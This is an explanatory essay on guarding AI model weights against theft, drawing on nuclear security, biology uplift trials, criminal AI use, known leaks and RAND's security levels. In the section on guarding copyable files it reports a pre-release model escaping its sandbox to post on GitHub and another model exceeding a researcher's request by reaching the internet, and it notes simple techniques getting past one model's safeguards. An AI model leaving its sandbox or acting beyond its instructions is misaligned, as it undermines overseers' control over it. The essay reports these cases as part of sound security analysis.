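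Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6 percent), which shows no difference either way. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the other group to complete it. The AI group did better at growing human cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, and did so about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

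A later analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND makes it harder to believe that hands-on skill is the real barrier, as some people took this result to prove. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the notebooks and AI conversations for the DNA assembly task. Of the 60 people in the AI group who got as far as requesting materials, 27 used the wrong pieces of DNA in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did. Choosing the pieces is done at a computer, and the models often gave bad advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes.

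If all 60 had used the right pieces and method and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who actually used them, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly were probably more careful or more able in other ways. It also covers only one task. But better advice alone could plausibly have raised the success rate considerably, so the trial should not reassure anyone about the models of late 2026.

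Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience is a poor safeguard, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues' results also give this argument some support. More than half of their novices without AI learned to grow human cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher.

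The trial left out other obstacles. Its organisers supplied a working laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. A real group would have to do all of this in secret. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world. Such trials test novices, whereas a group with a trained biologist would start from a much better position. Aum Shinrikyo had several trained biologists and its biological programme still failed, but it did not have AI to correct its mistakes.

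Automation could eventually weaken the barrier further. Scientists in Shanghai have built a laboratory called AutoDNA in which AI agents plan and carry out molecular biology experiments from requests in plain language. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that such systems reduce the skill their users need. But people built AutoDNA, prepared its chemicals and dealt with several equipment failures, and its demonstrations did not involve living cells. At present a terrorist group would need more expertise to build such a laboratory than to do the experiments by hand, so the more immediate danger is that the group gets access to somebody else's laboratory.

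### What people have done with open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model is in nearly the same position as a successful thief, so misuse of these models is the closest thing to direct evidence about stolen ones. However, open-weight models are somewhat weaker than current closed models. In AISI's cyber tests, two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

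Criminals have taken an interest in AI models. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes underground markets that sell custom models, models with their safeguards defeated, and AI-powered hacking services. The security firm Flashpoint counted more than 22 million illicit posts about AI in the first half of 2026, and its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) concludes that criminals now have easy access to open-source AI. Aaj News' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* reports on a study of open-source models running on computers around the world. The researchers could read the operators' instructions for about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5 percent of those could enable harmful activity. That is about 2 percent of all the models they observed, but the instructions for the other three-quarters are unknown.

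Many criminals don't bother with downloaded models, though. Transmit Security, another security firm, says they still use ordinary commercial AI extensively because convenience often matters more to them than performance. It cites CrowdStrike's finding that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550 percent more often than any other model. If fraudsters are content with a public chatbot, and can download a model when the chatbot refuses, keeping the best weights secret will not prevent much fraud. It may do more to limit advanced hacking, where a few months' lead in capability could matter a lot.

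Most of these figures measure talk. A forum post may be an advertisement, a boast or an attempt to cheat other criminals, and people mention famous products more than obscure ones. The firms that compile the figures also sell protection against the threat. Check Point Research acknowledges that most of the visible evidence comes from fairly unsophisticated forum users, and that more capable attackers leave far fewer traces. Records of nuclear smuggling overrepresent unsophisticated smugglers in the same way.

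The record is even less useful for judging extremists, because these firms mostly watch people who want money. A terrorist group that used a downloaded model to plan an attack would have no reason to advertise it, and no AI company would have a log of its requests. No mass-casualty biological attack is known to have occurred since capable open-weight models became available. But those models have been available for only a few years, and, as with nuclear weapons, the absence of an attack does not show what prevented one.

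### Bunn's example without the later steps

Bunn's nuclear example can illustrate how much depends on the steps after a theft. Suppose everyone who steals a model's weights can run the model and do the harm they intended, so both factors after acquisition are 1. The other inputs keep Bunn's values for nuclear material. Nobody has measured any of them for model weights, so the results are not estimates.

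| | Bunn's nuclear example | Same figures, no later obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of acquisition | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chance of a working weapon or model | 0.4 | 1 |
| Chance of delivery or use | 0.7 | 1 |
| Success per attempt | 5.6% | 20% |
| At least one success in ten years | 29% | 74% |

With six attempts in ten years, the last figure is 1 − (1 − 0.20)^6 = 0.74. Bringing it back down to 29 percent would require cutting the chance that each theft succeeds from 20 to 5.6 percent, or about 3.6-fold. Security alone would then have to limit the risk as much as security, bomb-building and delivery do together in the nuclear example.

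Removing the later steps makes success only 3.6 times as likely because Bunn thinks a group with material has a 40 percent chance of building a bomb. For someone who puts that chance at 1 percent, removing them makes success about 140 times as likely. As with AI advice on bomb-building, the harder someone thinks these steps are, the more their removal should worry that person.

The calculation fits fraud best, and fits cyberattacks reasonably well as models take over more of the expert's work. Even for these crimes, it gives only the chance of some success, and that success could be small. Bunn's example implies an expected loss of $1.17 trillion per decade. With a 74 percent chance of success, the harm from stolen weights would have to reach about $1.6 trillion to match that, far more than any known cyberattack has cost. But one theft could lead to many attacks, because a stolen model can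 be used repeatedly.

The calculation does not fit biological weapons, because the later factors are well below 1 for most groups. The 5 percent completion rate in Hong and colleagues' trial cannot be used in place of those factors, because a trained biologist should do better than the trial's novices, while a group that had to find its own materials and work in hiding should do worse. A group seeking biological weapons also might not need to steal a model, since it could download an open-weight one and put its effort into the laboratory.

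## What nuclear denial can and cannot teach about guarding model weights

A thief who has a model's weights needs little else to run it, so most of the protection has to come from preventing the theft. States have managed this fairly well with fissile material, but they had advantages that AI companies lack. Stolen uranium is missing from where it was stored, the known thieves found no real buyers, and a group that could not get any had no substitute.

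### Guarding something that anyone can copy

Stealing uranium leaves a plant with less of it, so the plant may discover the theft by checking its inventory. Copying model weights leaves the original file unchanged, so an inventory won't reveal the theft. The AI company has to notice the copying as it happens or find traces of it later in its computer logs.

Nobody can reliably get a stolen copy back, either. Seizing stolen uranium takes it off the market, but police who seize a drive full of weights can't know how many other copies exist. In 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that it would offer its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it. About a week later, someone posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove them, but the copies kept spreading.

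The size of the file does give a defender something to work with. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and a connection that carries one gigabit per second would need about three and a half hours to send them:

(1.56 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte) ÷ 10^9 bits per second ≈ 12,500 seconds.

If the company limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take more than 14 days. A server could still answer customers, because 10 megabits is over a million characters of text. Like the walls of a nuclear site, the limit would give guards time to respond. Anthropic announced controls of this kind in May 2025. They help only if somebody notices the unusual traffic, and they do not prevent an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

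Commercial use makes model weights harder to guard. A state can leave a warhead in a vault for decades, but a company earns money from a model only while it runs on machines that customers can reach, often in several data centres, each of which needs a complete copy. Bunn's point that the number of sites matters more than the tonnage at each therefore applies even more strongly to weights.

Unlike people who guard uranium, AI companies also have to consider that the model might help with its own escape. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reports that a pre-release OpenAI model got out of its sandbox, an isolated test environment, and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. A researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to break out of another isolated system, and it went further than he asked by finding a way to the wider internet. Leaving a sandbox is still much easier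 than moving an enormous file to a machine that can run it.

### Known thefts and leaks

No one has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading closed model's weights. The known cases involve smaller companies, models that a developer had shared with outsiders, or unfinished work. In October 2022 hackers broke into NovelAI, a small American company, and its image-generating models were soon circulating online. In January 2024 a language model that the French company Mistral had given to early customers appeared online. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of one of those customers and said the copy carried a watermark. A watermark can help trace a leaked model, much as laboratory analysis can help trace uranium, but it can't reverse the leak.

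The most recent case involved Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs and trains models for other businesses. The first intrusion came to light on 6 October 2026, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Later that month, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted some of the company's research machines and used it to reach Fireworks. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (Yang, 2026) reports that the intruders accessed unfinished model weights belonging to a small number of customers, along with passwords and fragments of datasets. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also lists model weights among the affected data. The weights seem to have been incidental, because the criminals mainly wanted credentials that let them use other people's AI models.

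Another incident involved Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected users because of its hacking ability. *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating* (Hart, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a small group of unauthorised people had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced its plan to restrict access. That is a serious failure of control, but a company can respond by closing accounts, which would not stop anyone from running a stolen copy of the weights.

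The short list of known thefts is only weak evidence that thefts are rare. According to KQED, California's frontier AI law requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents only if the incidents kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. A company that discovered a theft that did none of these things might therefore have no duty under that law to tell the state. Most uranium thieves were caught when they tried to sell what they had stolen, but an intelligence service that stole weights for its own use would have no reason to sell them.

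### Who would want stolen weights

Unlike the known uranium thieves, thieves who steal access to AI models have customers. Hackers take over a business's account with an AI provider and sell the use of it while the business pays the bill, a practice Google's security researchers call LLMjacking. Greig reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut the thieves off. Some gangs now specialise in breaking in and leave the selling to others.

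These customers want to use a model, and most don't need to own its weights. Stolen access comes with the victim's hardware, whereas a buyer of weights has to find a suitable server. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee adds that a thief could seldom make money by offering the public paid access to a stolen model, because the original company has more chips and lower costs. He assumes that only countries racing to build the most advanced AI would buy a stolen model. His post is a quick sketch without data, but the Fireworks case fits it well.

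Rival developers want the abilities that the weights contain. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a similar accusation by Anthropic against seven laboratories, which it said had used fake accounts and networks of intermediaries. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so its accusation alone would not be conclusive, but the agencies' warning supports it. If the accusations are right, demand for these abilities is strong, though developers can meet part of it through distillation without stealing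 the weights.

There is no public evidence that a terrorist group has tried to steal weights. If one did want to buy them, it would face fewer problems than al-Qaeda's uranium buyers, who could not tell real material from fake. A buyer of weights could test them by asking the model difficult questions. A swindler could secretly pass those questions to the company's own service, but the buyer could insist on a machine with no internet connection. The seller could also sell the same file many times. Mistrust ruined many uranium deals, but it would do much less to prevent sales of stolen weights.

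### Waiting instead of stealing

A group that cannot steal a model can wait for someone to release an equally good open-weight model, an option that a group that cannot get uranium does not have.

The wait for an open-weight model to match a closed one is short. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

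Open-weight models are further behind in hacking. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put that gap at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, gives two earlier estimates of the general gap.

| Measured by | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | about 3 months on average |
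| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | about 3 months |

The general estimates show no clear trend, since they come from two different indexes and differ by only a month. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed since 2025. All these figures compare open-weight models with publicly available closed models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap with companies' best internal models could be considerably longer.

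Stolen weights give a thief an advantage only until a comparable open-weight model comes out, whereas highly enriched uranium stolen in 1994 would still be good bomb material today. Weights are therefore worth most to a thief who takes them early. Suppose a company finishes a model, tests it for three months and then releases it, and an open-weight model matches its hacking ability six months later. A thief who takes the weights as soon as training ends is nine months ahead of everyone who waits for the open-weight model. A thief who takes them four months after the release is only two months ahead. Companies therefore have most reason to guard a model before the public has heard of it.

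The release of Mythos shows how a few months' head start can help defenders. Anthropic first gave the model to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, they reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was also good at building complete attacks. In their tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has an interest in making its own caution look worthwhile and a competitor look careless. But Epoch AI ranks GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model at hacking, and reports that the model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before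 users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

Also, after defenders find a flaw, somebody still has to write a fix and users have to install it. So the defenders' lead was useful, but the number of vulnerabilities they found overstates how much safer it made anyone.

Delay protects less well against biological weapons. A software company can repair a flaw in days, but a new vaccine takes far longer than five months to develop and distribute. A group planning a biological attack would also probably expect to spend years on it, as Aum did, so waiting half a year for a better model would hardly matter to it.

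An open-weight developer can make its model a worse substitute on purpose. Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks and reduced it before releasing the weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The general gap of three months may therefore be a poor guide to the gap in the most dangerous abilities. But a group looking for a hacking model can choose GLM-5.3 instead, so this restraint works only if every capable developer practises it.

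### RAND's attacker tiers and the developers' promises

The usual vocabulary for guarding model weights comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report sorts attackers into five tiers by the people, time and money behind an operation. It also defines five security levels, each of which should probably stop attackers in the tier with the same number.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Budget for one operation |
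|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | up to $1 billion |

The RAND report lists 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Money alone does not put a group in a high tier of attacker. Aum's reported $30 million for sarin exceeds the budget RAND assumes for the fourth tier, but RAND also assumes that tier has about a hundred experienced people working for a year with a state's resources. A terrorist group that hired criminals would probably belong in the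 third tier.

RAND's advice included keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access. It thought no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

Developers' public commitments in 2025 mostly covered the lower tiers. When Anthropic tightened its security that May, it said the new standard should stop criminal gangs, terrorist groups and most insiders. The standard did not cover states' most sophisticated attacks or insiders with unusually good access or skills. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework tied its recommendations to RAND's levels and reserved the strictest recommendations for models that could automate AI research.

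These promises did not cover the insiders with the best access, who are the hardest to stop. The nuclear record suggests that insiders should cause the most concern, because they took part in nearly every documented nuclear theft. A company understandably would not promise to stop theft by the few engineers who have to work with the weights, but a foreign intelligence service would try to recruit those engineers.

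Outsiders can't easily check which security level a company has reached. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that most leading laboratories are finishing the second level and moving towards the third, with perhaps a few starting on the fourth. The speaker adds that nobody has stated this publicly. If the estimate is right, a well-organised criminal syndicate would have a fair chance of stealing model weights from many of them.

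### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

A prominent case for borrowing from nuclear policy is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They want governments to keep powerful AI away from rogue actors, as governments try to do with weapons of mass destruction. That means tracking advanced chips roughly as states track fissile material, guarding weights against theft and building safeguards into the models. They think even rival states could cooperate on this, because no government wants terrorists to have such tools.

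AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison for three reasons. AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly peaceful uses, while the most important use of nuclear technology is a weapon. AI has no input as easy to control as uranium or plutonium. The value of AI rises gradually with its quality, but even an old, crude nuclear weapon completely changes a country's position.

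The second reason is the most important for weights. The nuclear regime works like an export cartel, and a cartel needs something that nobody can get elsewhere. Advanced chips come closest because a few companies dominate their design and production, but smugglers have brought large numbers of them into China. Better algorithms can also partly make up for weaker chips. According to the commentary, export controls are likely to gain time at best, and it would be better to govern AI through standards bodies like those for medicines and civil aviation.

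The commentary is a good argument against expecting an international agency to stop the spread of AI in general, but a less convincing one against guarding a particular file. A company can keep thieves from its own weights even if it cannot stop others from developing the same ability later. The question, according to the commentary, is what to do with the time that controls provide, and the defenders who used Mythos had a reasonable answer to it.

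The gradual value of better models also supports guarding weights in one respect. Someone who steals a model slightly better than the free ones gains only a little, so an occasional theft would usually be less disastrous than the loss of enough uranium for a bomb. This would no longer hold if a company made a sudden leap. According to the commentary, a future breakthrough could give AI the all-or-nothing value of a nuclear weapon, but this is unproven.

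Hendrycks and his co-authors argue more convincingly than their critics about theft, but less convincingly about the broader question of how long any country can keep others from catching up.

### Stopping weaker attackers when states get through

The nuclear precedent suggests that it is worth spending heavily to stop other groups from stealing weights, even if the most capable states can steal them anyway. Nuclear security leaves the United States and Russia with their bombs, but it is still useful because it keeps uranium from groups that nobody can deter. A state that steals a model already has skilled hackers and weapons laboratories, and it has something to lose from retaliation. A criminal gang or a terrorist group would probably gain more from the same file and has less reason to be careful with it. There are also many more criminal gangs than top intelligence agencies.

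The main objection is that the state's copy may leak, as state-held software has before. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had belonged to the US National Security Agency. Within weeks of the most damaging release, the WannaCry attack used one of the tools to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. The United States blamed North Korea for the attack. A state that steals weights may guard them no better than the NSA, one of the world's best-resourced agencies, guarded its own tools.

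The following numbers are invented to illustrate how much this objection weakens the case for partial protection. Suppose the developer's copy has a 2 percent chance per year of leaking to the public, a copy held by a state has a 10 percent chance, and an equally good open-weight model comes out after six months.

| | Chance of a public leak within six months |
|---|---|
| Developer's copy only | 1 − 0.98^0.5 = 1% |
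| Developer's copy and a state's copy | 1 − (0.98 × 0.90)^0.5 = 6% |

The state's theft makes a leak about six times as likely, but criminals and terrorists would still have a 94 percent chance of having to wait for an open-weight substitute. If the state's copy had a 50 percent annual chance of leaking, the chance of a leak within six months would be 30 percent, and partial protection would be worth noticeably less. A longer wait would also make a leak in the meantime more likely.

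A state could also give the weights to terrorists deliberately. It would have weaker reasons to refuse than it would with a nuclear weapon. A government that gives away a copy of a file still has the file. Investigators would have trouble tracing a copy that had passed through several hands, and an attack that used it might leave no sign of which model was involved. The government would still be arming people it could not control, who might attack its own computers, so such gifts may not be likely. But the nuclear case is not enough evidence that deterrence would prevent them.

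### Which nuclear practices carry over

Graded protection carries over well to model weights. A company can reserve its strictest measures for models that show dangerous abilities in tests. The level of protection a model needs can also fall over time. Once an open-weight model has all the dangerous abilities of an older closed one, stealing the older one adds little danger, though the company may still want to protect its investment.

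Nuclear security's attention to insiders also applies to model weights, because an employee with access can help a thief steal files as well as nuclear material. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while he was secretly working with Chinese companies. He had uploaded the files, which were not model weights, to a personal account over about a year. A jury convicted him in January 2026. A rule that two people must approve any access to the weights is the same precaution nuclear plants take when they forbid staff to work alone.

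Model weights, like uranium, are only as secure as the least secure site that holds them. In the second Fireworks breach, that site was the cloud provider. RAND's advice to keep fewer copies has the same logic as removing highly enriched uranium from research reactors, but it is harder to carry out because customers want fast service everywhere. Across the industry, the weakest point is the least careful developer with a strong model, and other companies can't make that developer improve its security.

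The nuclear strategy of relying on later barriers does not carry over to model weights, except partly in biology, where an attacker still needs materials and laboratory work. Governments can strengthen those barriers directly, for instance by requiring companies that sell custom DNA to check their orders and customers. This would help just as much against someone who had downloaded an open-weight model as against someone who had stolen a closed one.
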